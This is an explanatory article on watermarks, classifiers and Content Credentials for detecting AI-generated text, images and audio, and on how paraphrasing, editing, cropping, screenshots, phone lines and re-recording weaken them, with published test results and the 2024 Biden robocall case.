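Keyrings, which Mistral announced on 2 December 2026, picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Mistral reports that it detects 91–95% of 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a higher share than SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2 detects. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each found their own method to be at least as good as its rivals, but the differences can be small. TextSeal2's two-point lead over SynthID-Text and textGrain, for example, is within the margin of error.

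The differences are much larger with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model accepts them or replaces some. The replacements, about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, can lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 89% to 50% and textGrain's from 89% to 67%, whereas TextSeal2 still detected 89%. Meta decided how to combine the other two methods with speculative decoding, and its choices may have put them at a disadvantage. textGrain's rate was 84% with its own procedure, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

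### Why some texts carry little signal

All these watermarks require the model to have more than one suitable next word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't influence the choice.

In Aaronson's method, a token's average score depends on how many options the model had. A token that the model was certain to write scores 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text. The average is 1.5 if the model chose between two equally likely tokens, and about 2.1 if it chose among four. A text consisting only of even choices between two tokens would typically pass a 1% threshold after about 30 tokens. If only one token in ten offered such a choice and the rest were certain, the text would need more than 2,000 tokens, because the certain tokens add noise but no signal.

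Real text is often closer to the second case. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), Tsur, Long and colleagues found that one token has a probability above 50% in over 90% of a language model's choices. They note that code is especially difficult to watermark because the next token is nearly fixed. Comments inside code can carry more of the watermark, since their wording is freer. In OpenAI's tests, detection rates were also much lower for mathematics than for psychology.

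Short passages are hard to detect even when the wording is free. As a text gets longer, the signal grows in proportion to its length, but the noise grows only with the square root. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the earlier example, the score is 0.3 × √T:

| Length in tokens | Approximate length in words | Average z |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 150 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 600 | 8.5 |

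At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would miss more than half of 50-token passages even if nobody had edited them. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

A better detector can recover some of the lost signal. TextSeal's detector runs the text through a smaller language model to estimate how much choice there was at each position, and gives the most weight to the tokens with the most choice. It also searches for watermarked passages instead of scoring only the document as a whole, which helps when someone has pasted a few generated paragraphs into their own essay. In Meta's tests, the search still worked when the document was ten times as long as the watermarked part, while detectors that scored the whole document failed.

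### How image and audio watermarks work

Images and audio have much more room for a watermark. A photograph contains millions of color values, and small changes to them are invisible. The developer can therefore watermark the finished file without changing how the generator produces it. One neural network, the encoder, can add the watermark, and a second, the detector, can look for it.

Developers train the two networks together. For images, each round of training goes roughly like this:

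1. The encoder makes small changes to an image.
2. Software distorts the result at random, for example by cropping, resizing or compressing it.
3. The detector receives distorted images with and without the watermark, and estimates which ones carry it.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and to make the encoder's changes harder to see.

Over many rounds, the encoder learns to produce a pattern that survives these distortions, and the detector gets better at recognising what is left of it. The two aims in the last step conflict, since a stronger pattern is easier to detect but also easier to see. The watermark may not survive a distortion that the developer leaves out of the training.

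*SynthID-Image* by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describes Google's system for images, which adds the watermark after a generator has made the image. By the time of the paper, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder that works on finished images doesn't depend on how the generator works, so it is easier to offer to other companies.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, Meta's watermark for speech, which applies the same idea to sound. An encoder produces a faint sound that the software adds to the recording. Training penalises changes that people could hear, but less heavily where louder sounds would mask them.

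While training AudioSeal, the team also removed the watermark from random stretches of each recording, so the detector had to classify each of the thousands of audio samples per second separately. This lets it locate the altered words, whereas Meta's Voicebox classifier averaged its scores over the whole recording. AudioSeal's watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough to distinguish 65,536 versions of a model.

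Unlike with text watermarks, the developer can't calculate these detectors' false positive rate from a simple formula, because no such formula predicts how a neural network will respond to an unmarked photograph. The developer has to measure the rate on large numbers of unmarked files, as with a classifier.

### What the current detectors look for

Many of the current tools also read Content Credentials. When a developer's software signs a file, it calculates a short digital fingerprint of the contents and includes it in the signed information. A checking tool recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. If they differ, the file has changed since it was signed. A valid signature is stronger evidence than a statistical match because it practically never arises by chance.

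A positive result from either type of signal has limited meaning. OpenAI warns that its tool for images and audio doesn't show whether a file is accurate or unedited, who created it, or why.

The table lists the main detectors that developers offered in late 2026. The two text detectors are open only to approved organisations.

| Developer | Medium | Signal | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
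| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID; Gemini also reads Content Credentials | An AI tool from Google or one of its partners made or edited the content |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID; Content Credentials for images | The file was generated with or exported from OpenAI's tools |
| OpenAI | Text | textGrain | An OpenAI model probably wrote or reworked at least part of the text |
| Anthropic | Text | Claude's version of SynthID-Text | Claude probably wrote, edited or translated at least part of the text |
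| Anthropic | Images and other files | Content Credentials | Claude made or processed the file |
| Meta | Images, audio, video | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | The content probably came from one of Meta's AI tools |
| ByteDance | Images, video | Invisible watermark; Content Credentials | A ByteDance product such as TikTok or CapCut generated or edited the content with AI |
| ElevenLabs | Audio | Watermark; a trained classifier if there is none | An ElevenLabs model probably generated the audio |

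## Do text detectors still work after editing, paraphrase and translation?

OpenAI's textGrain detector catches most unedited passages of a few hundred words, but misses most passages in which a quarter of the words have been replaced with synonyms. OpenAI set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. On watermarked text about psychology, the detector flagged about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages, Rijo reports. In OpenAI's test of edited 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

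Even after such heavy editing, a positive result is strong evidence that a passage was generated, but a negative result is very weak evidence that a person wrote it. Suppose someone checks 200 passages of this length, 100 written by people and 100 generated by OpenAI's models, with a quarter of the words in the generated ones replaced. The detector would flag 17 of the generated passages and one of the human ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. But the 83 generated passages it missed would make up 46% of the 182 it didn't flag.

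Rewording a whole text weakens the pattern that detectors look for more than swapping single words does. According to Rijo, the pattern mostly disappears when people reword or translate the text. It is weaker in mathematical writing even before editing, so fewer changes are probably enough to push it below the detection threshold.

### Why small edits do so much damage

The detector scores each token using that token and the ones just before it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that textGrain and SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens, so a token's score stays intact only if all five tokens are unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% of the scores (0.75⁵) stay intact. The other 76% become noise, no higher on average than scores in unmarked text.

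The 200-token text in the earlier example had a z of 4.2. If edits leave 24% of the scores intact, z falls to about 1.0, below the threshold of 2.33. The detector would flag about 97% of such texts before the edits and about 9% afterwards.

OpenAI's measured rate of 17% is somewhat better than this, perhaps because OpenAI counted replaced words, not tokens. Five tokens span a little under four words, so the share of intact scores is closer to 0.75^3.75, or 34%. A passage that starts with a 92% chance of detection would then have about a 15% chance. With 10% of words replaced, the same method gives 57%, compared with a measured 66%. This rough estimate accounts for most of the drop in detection.

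Editing weakens a watermark less when the watermark uses fewer preceding tokens. The table applies the same calculation to three designs, each starting from a z-score of 4.2. The last column shows how much longer the edited text would have to be to reach 4.2 again.

| Preceding tokens used | Scores intact if 10% of tokens change | Scores intact if 25% change | z after 25% change | Length needed to restore z |
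|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed green list) | 90% | 75% | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| One (the original green-list scheme, TextSeal) | 81% | 56% | 2.4 | 3.2 times |
| Four (SynthID-Text, textGrain) | 59% | 24% | 1.0 | 18 times |

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) proposes the design in the first row, which keeps the same green list throughout, and proves that it is twice as robust to edits as the original green-list scheme. This makes sense because changing one token damages one score instead of two.

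Developers accept weaker protection against editing because longer contexts have other advantages. Dao and colleagues note that a watermark that depends on more tokens is harder for outsiders to learn or fake. With a short context, a key may by chance favor word pairs that are common in human writing, which raises the false positive rate.

The damage also depends on where the edits fall. Suppose someone replaces 50 of the 200 tokens, all in the second half. The first 100 tokens are intact and have a z of 3.0 on their own, which is enough for detection. A detector that looks for marked stretches, as TextSeal's does, could find them, whereas a score for the whole text would average about 2.2 and often fall below the threshold. *ByteMark* (2026), which presents a watermark meant to work across different language models, recommends this kind of search where developers expect edited text. But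 the search needs a stricter threshold, because each additional stretch it tests adds another chance of a false positive.

A better statistical test may catch a little more edited text. OpenAI's detector adds up all the scores, so many noisy scores can hide a few very high ones. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose counting how many scores lie above each of several cut-offs, then finding the cut-off where the count most exceeds what chance would produce. They prove that when a fixed share of the text has lost its watermark, their test's miss rate falls faster with length than OpenAI's does. The proof describes what happens as texts become very long, so the gain on a single page may be small.

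### How SynthID-Text copes with rewriting

Tests of SynthID-Text, the method behind both Claude's watermark and Gemini's, mostly suggest that people can remove the watermark by rewriting the whole text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, some users objected that it was useless because anyone could remove it, and others that nobody could escape it.

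Light, random damage weakens detection less. In ByteMark's experiments, software either deleted about 15% of the words or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. SynthID-Text still had an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95, which means that a watermarked text scored higher than a human one in more than 95% of pairs. ByteMark warns that a detector with such a high AUC can still miss many watermarked texts. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of exactly 0.95 catches only 50% of watermarked texts when it is set to wrongly flag 1% of human ones.

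Paraphrasing is much more damaging. In 2025, Liang and colleagues tested ten text watermarks against twelve kinds of alteration. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite their finding that SynthID-Text's true positive rate fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One round of paraphrasing by ChatGPT brought all ten methods below 30%.

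Liang and colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to Gemini or Claude. Detection rates differed greatly even among the models they used. Under the same alteration, the original green-list watermark had a detection rate of 86% on text from Meta's OPT and 33% on text from its newer LLaMA 3.

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) also found that detection of SynthID-Text drops sharply after even light paraphrasing or translation. SynthID's signal depends on exact tokens, and very few runs of five tokens are likely to survive translation, even if the text is translated back into the original language. The paper proposes SynGuard, which adds a second signal by steering the model, as it writes, towards words that a separate component favors based on the text's meaning. A paraphrase changes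 the words but keeps most of the meaning, so this signal should survive better than one that depends on exact tokens. SynGuard keeps SynthID's signal because it relies on a secret key, which makes the watermark harder to remove for someone without the key.

Tamim and Khan's own experiment produced the most extreme result, but it is weak evidence about Google's detector. To test whether a watermark would hold up as evidence in court, they had a small language model paraphrase watermarked texts and kept only paraphrases that an automated check judged close in meaning to the originals. Of 59 paraphrases of texts that the detector had originally flagged, it flagged only one.

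The detector in this experiment, an open-source version of SynthID-Text, missed 24 of the 30 watermarked texts before anyone paraphrased them. The 59 paraphrases therefore all come from the other six texts, which were probably already close to the detection threshold. The experiment does suggest that rewriting takes little computing power, since the paraphrasing model had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2 in 2019.

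### The dispute of 2023

Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about whether detectors could survive paraphrase. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that reliable detection may be impossible against someone determined to avoid it. They proved a limit on how well any detector can do:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

Here *D* measures how much the range of texts a model produces differs from the range people produce. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If *D* is 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.875. If paraphrasing reduces *D* to 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

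Krishna and colleagues built a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and used it to test several detectors, including OpenAI's text classifier and a watermark. Paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a tool that relies on a language model's word probabilities, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who had proposed the green-list watermark, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked people to rewrite watermarked texts thoroughly, and the detector could still recognise the watermark once it had about 800 tokens on average, with a threshold that allowed one false positive in 100,000. Their explanation was that paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original wording, which add up as the text gets longer.

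These findings are compatible. If a rewrite left half of the scores intact, the z of the 800-token text in the earlier example would fall from 8.5 to about 4.2, roughly the threshold for one false positive in 100,000. The z of a 200-token text would fall from 4.2 to 2.1, and the detector would miss the text more often than not even at a false positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit also loosens with length, because small differences between human and generated writing accumulate over many sentences and increase *D*.

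The teams also measured success differently. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and specialised models paraphrase the texts, AUC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens, far better than guessing. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that the detector catches only about 20% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. People comparing averages could therefore call a watermark robust even though it would be considered broken by anyone who needs a verdict on a single short text.

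The remaining difference is how thoroughly the text is rewritten. A paraphrase that keeps whole phrases leaves some of the watermark in place, while one that keeps none removes it however long the text is. In August 2024, OpenAI similarly described a text watermark it had not released as effective against paraphrasing, which it called "localized tampering", but weaker against translation, in a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Later tests support the pessimistic view for texts of ordinary length, since a single pass through ChatGPT defeated most detection in Liang and colleagues' study. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 800 tokens are about 600 words, a reasonable length for an essay but much longer than most emails, reviews or social media posts.

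### Signals that survive a rewrite

Krishna and colleagues addressed paraphrasing with their system for matching suspect texts against stored outputs. It does better than a watermark because it can compare meaning, which people who paraphrase a text usually want to keep. To evade it, they would have to change what the text says, which often defeats the purpose of generating it.

Matching reduces users' privacy because the developer has to keep a searchable record of what its model wrote for everyone, including private letters and answers to medical questions. A user who deletes a conversation might reasonably expect the record to disappear too. Restricting the detector's answer to yes or no doesn't solve the problem. An employer who suspects that an employee used a chatbot to draft a complaint could submit a guess at its contents, and a match would reveal that someone had generated something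 similar. A watermark doesn't require a record of outputs. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds the watermark, without revealing prompts or conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted matching for its text detector.

A trained classifier may still flag a generated text after an AI has paraphrased it, because the paraphrase is also AI text. Dao and colleagues mention a related case, in which Pangram's latest classifier flags some peer reviews that people wrote and then had an AI polish. However, a classifier can't show which company's model wrote the original text. If the paraphrasing model has its own watermark, the new text may carry that watermark instead of the original's.

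### Which misusers get caught

Text watermarks work best against people who copy long passages unchanged, such as a student who pastes in a whole essay or a website that publishes generated articles. When Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report, their version detected 99.9% of unedited 1,000-token texts. Many people who misuse a model may well copy its text without editing it, particularly if they don't know about the watermark.

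Many people edit generated text before using it. *EntroBench* (2026), a benchmark for text watermarks, found that common user behavior can substantially weaken the watermark signal even when users aren't trying to hide anything. A student who revises a generated essay to make it sound more natural may therefore escape detection without trying to.

Detectors can also give unfair results. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that someone who only swaps a few synonyms into a generated text may still pass. A person who wrote their own text and asked Claude only for help with the phrasing may fail. The detector measures how much of the model's wording remains, which is a poor guide to how much of the work a student did.

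Deliberately rewriting a text usually gets it past detectors, and it takes little effort because someone running a propaganda or fraud campaign can have software reword every message. Such campaigns also tend to use short messages, which detectors often miss even when nobody has edited them.

Investigators may still be able to detect a campaign by combining the scores of its messages. Suppose an account has published 18 posts of 200 tokens each, and someone has replaced a quarter of the tokens in each. The posts have an average z of only 1.0, but combining all 18 gives a z of about 4.2, as strong as the signal in one unedited post. This works only if the account used the same watermarked model for most of its posts and the rewriting left some of the original wording in place.

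## Do image and audio detectors still work after cropping, screenshots and re-recording?

Some image watermarks survive ordinary editing much better than others. In July 2026 Meta previewed a public detector alongside its new image generator, Muse Image, and said it could recognise the generator's pictures even after cropping. When Reuters tested 40 Muse Image pictures, the detector recognised all the originals but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

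Forty pictures is a small sample, so the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. AI or Not, which sells a competing detector, got a similar result in a larger test, where Meta's tool recognised only 36 of 102 cropped pictures. The tool did much worse on landscapes and other scenes (5 of 52) than on portraits, food and objects (31 of 50). AI or Not benefits if Meta's tool looks bad, but this difference is plausible. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) notes that an invisible watermark is harder to add to pictures with little structure, and many landscapes contain a lot of plain sky.

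Cropping removes part of a watermark's pattern, which leaves the detector with less evidence, as a shorter text would. It also changes the pattern's scale, because detectors of this kind typically resize every picture to a fixed number of pixels. If a crop keeps a third of the area, resizing makes the remaining pattern about 1.7 (√3) times its usual width and height. The detector can handle this only if its training included crops that severe.

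A negative result from Meta's tool is therefore weak evidence that a cropped picture didn't come from Muse Image. Suppose a fact-checker submits 200 heavily cropped pictures, 100 of them from Muse Image. At the miss rate Reuters found, the tool would fail to flag 55 of those 100. Even with no false positives, 35% of the pictures it didn't flag would be from Muse Image.

### Google's tests of SynthID

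Google's own tests suggest that a watermark can survive cropping. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of the image watermark that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday change, including compression, rotation, color filters and added text or logos, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting. They used a single threshold throughout, set to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest changes.

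The table shows the share of watermarked pictures that each detector recognised. Watermark Anything and Video Seal are open-source watermarks from Meta, and StegaStamp is an academic one from 2020.

| Watermark | All changes, random strength | Spatial changes, random strength | All changes, harshest | Combined changes, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
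| Watermark Anything | 91% | 84% | 83% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 89% | 68% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

All four detectors recognised nearly every unaltered picture. The largest gaps appeared with spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation, and with several changes at once. This fits the Reuters result, although the watermark in Muse Image may differ from Meta's open-source ones.

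The comparison probably favors SynthID, because Google chose the 30 changes and most likely trained its own watermark to withstand many of them, but used the other watermarks as their makers had published them. Still, a recognition rate of 99.7% under the harshest settings would be excellent. If one picture in a hundred carried the watermark, about 91% of flags would be correct, compared with 66% for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 classifier.

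SynthID-O can also carry a 136-bit message, which can show which customer's product made the picture. After editing, this message is harder to read than the watermark is to detect. Under the harshest combined changes, the detector read 89% of the bits correctly, so about 15 of the 136 were wrong on average. Unless the message has enough redundancy to correct these errors, a detector may find SynthID in a heavily edited picture but not be able to tell which customer's product made it.

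### Screenshots and photographs of screens

A screenshot changes a picture fairly little. It copies the colors on the screen, often at a different size, and sharing the picture usually compresses it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) imitates this by shrinking a picture to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. The SynthID watermark was still detectable in real screenshots of the fake McConnell picture.

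Detectors may not always work after these changes. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a very small test in which Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's own generator, but OpenAI's tool missed a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture after recognising the original. OpenAI's tool checks for both a watermark and Content Credentials, and a screenshot removes the credentials. The tool may have recognised the original only by its credentials, in which case the watermark might have been missing or too weak even before the screenshot. eWeek doesn't report which signal the tool found.

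Photographing a screen with a phone is a harsher change. The EBU saw Google's detector miss a Google-generated picture photographed this way, but it mentions only one example, so it isn't clear how often this happens. The photo is often taken at an angle, with blur, glare, noise and interference patterns from the screen's pixel grid. The watermark has to survive all of this at once, and combined changes were the hardest category for SynthID-O even in Google's tests.

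### Deliberate removal and AI editing

These tests cover edits that people make for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to remove a watermark will keep looking for an edit that works, so a detector that works after 99.98% of random edits may still be easy to evade. Gowal and colleagues describe training against such worst cases as "largely unsolved" and perfect security as impossible. Google aims to make removal too expensive to do at scale for people without access to the watermarking model.

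An attacker can use a public detector to check whether an attack has worked. One defense that Gowal and colleagues mention is to limit how many files a person can check. Google can also retrain the detector when it learns of a new attack, but it can't strengthen the watermark in pictures already in circulation. The EBU reports that internet users have made tools that they say remove SynthID.

AI editing can remove a watermark by accident. Someone may ask another company's model to change the background of a picture without knowing that the picture has a watermark, and the model may redraw the whole image. Gowal and colleagues list this kind of regeneration as a method of attack because it can remove the watermark, while *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), which sets up a benchmark of eight watermarks and five AI editors, treats such edits as ordinary use. As AI editing becomes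 more common, it will be harder to tell ordinary edits from attacks.

### How classifiers and credentials compare

Shrinking a picture can weaken a trained classifier much more than cropping it. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) tested detectors of AI-edited pictures on 1,950 edits and 1,950 ordinary photographs. The best detector, a retrained version of the forensic tool TruFor, had an AUC of 0.991 on the original files. Cropping each side to 80% of its length reduced the AUC to 0.981, and strong compression reduced it to 0.959, but shrinking the pictures to half their width and height reduced it to 0.726.

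If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.991 means the detector catches about 85% of edited pictures at a 1% false positive rate, compared with only 7% at an AUC of 0.726. Shrinking lowers detection because it merges neighbouring pixels, which erases the fine statistical traces that classifiers rely on. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, although this crop was milder than those in the Reuters test.

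Many platforms shrink pictures automatically, so this weakness affects even people who aren't trying to hide anything. Training may reduce it. OpenAI reported over 95% accuracy for its DALL·E 3 classifier on resized pictures, but the company may have resized them less.

Content Credentials are the most fragile signal. Messaging platforms and screenshots remove them, according to *aiAuthZ* (2026). A watermark can sometimes help restore them by leading software to a stored copy. ElevenLabs hopes to use SynthID this way for audio, according to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*.

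### The New Hampshire robocall

Audio detectors face another difficulty because suspicious speech often arrives by phone. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote until November. The security company Pindrop estimated a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, later confirmed that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs' product in less than 20 minutes for $1.

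The fact-checking site PolitiFact got a copy of the call from the state attorney general's office and uploaded it to ElevenLabs' classifier in March 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, reports that the tool gave a 2% probability that the audio came from ElevenLabs, which it labeled "very unlikely". Pindrop said it got a result of 84% from the same tool.

PolitiFact and Pindrop may have used different copies of the recording. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told PolitiFact that compression and other factors can destroy the features that detectors look for. Heavier compression in PolitiFact's copy could explain their different results. ElevenLabs did not respond to PolitiFact's request for comment.

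Two other tools estimated whether any AI had made the recording. AI or Not rated it "likely human", and its chief executive blamed the amount of noise in the file. DeepFake-O-Meter, from Lyu's laboratory, gave a 69.7% probability of AI generation, so on this file a general detector recognised the developer's product better than the developer's own tool did.

ElevenLabs had reported over 90% accuracy on audio that had been re-encoded or had echo added, but anyone who trusted PolitiFact's 2% result would have ruled out the correct source. One file can't establish an error rate, but this one shows how misleading an average can be for a real recording.

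### What phone lines and rooms do to sound

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Generated speech often contains much higher frequencies, and the line removes any traces of generation or parts of a watermark at those frequencies. The phone system also compresses the speech with a codec, software that reduces the sound to a simplified description and rebuilds something similar at the other end. The codec keeps what listeners need to understand the words, but it may discard details that a detector needs.

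Codecs and platforms also add traces. AI or Not's chief executive told NPR that phone calls, YouTube videos and TikTok videos each leave a different kind of trace (*Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*). A classifier trained on clean files may not have learned to distinguish these traces from those left by a voice generator.

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again changes the sound differently. The microphone picks up the direct sound together with many delayed echoes from the walls and furniture:

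y(t) = Σₖ h(k) · x(t − k) + noise

Here *x* is the original sound, *y* is the new recording, and *h(k)* is the strength of the sound that arrives *k* samples late. Together, the values of *h* form the room impulse response, which is roughly what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. They also reflect how the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If the echoes last 0.3 seconds and the recording has 16,000 samples per second, each sample of *y* combines 4,800 samples of *x*. Fine patterns can get lost in this mixing even when the words remain easy to understand.

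### Experiments with re-recorded speech

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured how re-recording affects trained classifiers. They played and re-recorded real speech and speech generated by four models, in six languages, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, producing 132.5 hours of recordings. All six publicly available detectors they tested did worse on the re-recorded speech than on the original files.

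The team then trained the best detector design on several datasets and examined the most successful version more closely. Its equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. The table shows its results at a fixed threshold, with the detection rate averaged over the four speech models. For the last column, the team retrained the detector on speech to which software had added the measured room echoes.

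| | Original files | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated speech detected | 91% | 55% | 68% |
| Real speech wrongly flagged | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Equal error rate | 4.7% | 18.2% | 11% |

Re-recording made the detector miss more generated speech but had almost no effect on how it classified real speech. A positive result was therefore still fairly reliable. If half the recordings were generated, 96% of those flagged would be generated. But 32% of those not flagged would also be generated, compared with 8% before re-recording.

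When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files instead of re-recording them, the detector's accuracy on each speech model changed by at most about three percentage points, so noise alone doesn't explain the drop. Echoes and the sound of the equipment seem to cause it, which fits the formula. Retraining on these echoes helped, but the team used echoes from the same rooms and equipment as in the test, so the improvement would probably be smaller in an unfamiliar room.

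Some detectors made the opposite mistake and flagged real speech as generated after it was re-recorded. They had been trained on older datasets in which the generated speech often had poorer sound quality than the real speech, so they learned to treat poor quality as a sign of AI.

None of these detectors came from the developer of the speech models in the test. But ElevenLabs' classifier, like them, looks for unintended traces, so there is little reason to expect it to be immune.

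### Do audio watermarks do better?

Audio watermarks survive some everyday changes, but the few published tests of re-recording are discouraging. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of alteration and found that none survived them all. AudioSeal, Meta's watermark for speech, withstood MP3 compression, background noise and the removal of high frequencies, so it might survive the narrow frequency range of a phone call. It failed when the testers changed the pitch or speed, cut out parts of the recording, or added room echo with software.

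To test re-recording, the team played watermarked clips on a laptop and recorded them from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 meters away. Most watermarks, including AudioSeal, failed at 0.5 meters. WavMark and Timbre, two academic watermarks, worked well at that distance, but none worked at 5 meters. The team used only five clips for each watermark, so the exact results are uncertain.

These tests are also stricter than checking only whether speech is AI-generated. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the watermark's hidden message the software could recover, and recovering about 50% of the bits is no better than guessing. AudioSeal has a separate signal for whether a watermark is present, as SynthID-O does for images. That signal may survive in some recordings whose message is lost, which would be enough to show that the speech is generated.

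Wen and colleagues attribute WavMark and Timbre's resistance to cuts and speed changes to the way both watermarks repeat their pattern throughout the recording. This repetition didn't help when the team used AI models to make watermarked speech sound like a different speaker. About half of the bits then came out wrong for every watermark they tested, which is no better than guessing.

ElevenLabs began adding SynthID to its audio in June 2026. Fletcher writes that the watermark survives trimming, compression, speed changes and conversion to other file types, and Google DeepMind says its audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes. If they are right, SynthID handles speed changes better than AudioSeal did in Wen and colleagues' tests. But neither company gives error rates for these changes or mentions phone calls or re-recording. Nobody seems to have published an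 independent test of ElevenLabs' new Audio Detector.

If the watermark fails, the detector's backup is the old classifier for earlier speech models, which doesn't help much. No audio from before June 2026 has the watermark, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* (2026), so the watermark and the classifier cover mostly different recordings. If a robocall used a current ElevenLabs model and the phone line destroyed the watermark, the classifier would probably miss the call too. For the 2024 robocall, the new tool would have to rely on the same kind of classifier that gave PolitiFact a result of 2%.

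ElevenLabs could train a new classifier for its current models, but the watermark might interfere with the training. Müller and Debus (2026) found that if all the generated speech in the training data has a watermark and the human speech doesn't, the classifier may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the speech. It then misses generated speech that has lost its watermark, which is when the classifier is needed as a backup. It may also flag a real recording if someone has added the watermark to it. A developer could probably avoid this by training the classifier on copies of its audio saved before watermarking.

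### Which everyday routes the signals survive

The table combines these results with developers' reports about their own tools. "Unknown" means there is no direct test of a developer's current detector.

| How the item reaches the person checking it | Content Credentials | Watermark | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the original file | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Through an app that compresses or shrinks pictures | Rarely | Usually | Poorly if the app shrinks them a lot |
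| As a screenshot | No | Usually with SynthID | Depends on the size of the screenshot |
| As a heavily cropped picture | Rarely | Yes in Google's tests; often not with Meta's | Unknown |
| As a photograph of a screen | No | SynthID failed in one reported case | Unknown |
| As a compressed audio file | Rarely | Usually | Less reliably than the original |
| As a recording of a phone call | No | Unknown | Unreliable in the robocall case |
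| As audio re-recorded from a loudspeaker | No | Usually not in a small test; SynthID unknown | Often not |

Fake political pictures mostly spread as screenshots and compressed copies, which SynthID handles well. Voice fraud happens largely over the phone, where the evidence that detectors work is weakest. A more basic problem, which Lyu raised with PolitiFact, is that the person who answers may not realise the voice is generated, or may have no chance to record it and so have nothing to upload to a detector.

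## Can a developer's detector recognise content from other models?

A detector that catches nearly all of the content from its developer's own model may miss most content from other developers' models. OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3 caught about 98% of that model's images, but OpenAI reported that it flagged only about 5–10% of images from other AI models.

OpenAI built the classifier only to identify images made by DALL·E 3, so its flags on images from rivals' models were mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 AI images came from DALL·E 3, the classifier would flag 98 of those and 45 to 90 of the other 900, so roughly a third to a half of the flagged images would come from other models.

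Whether detection carries over to other models depends on the type of detector. The accidental traces that a trained classifier detects are often similar in related generators. A developer's watermark appears in other companies' output only if those companies have agreed to use it.

### Why classifiers partly transfer

Many video generators first produce a small, compressed version of a video and then enlarge it. The enlarging step repeats the same operations across each frame, which leaves faint patterns at regular intervals. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that different generators share. Ordinary video compression removed most of them and added new horizontal and vertical patterns to both real and generated videos. But some fine diagonal patterns survived, and they appeared in the output of every generator the team examined, including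 one that works on a different principle from the rest.

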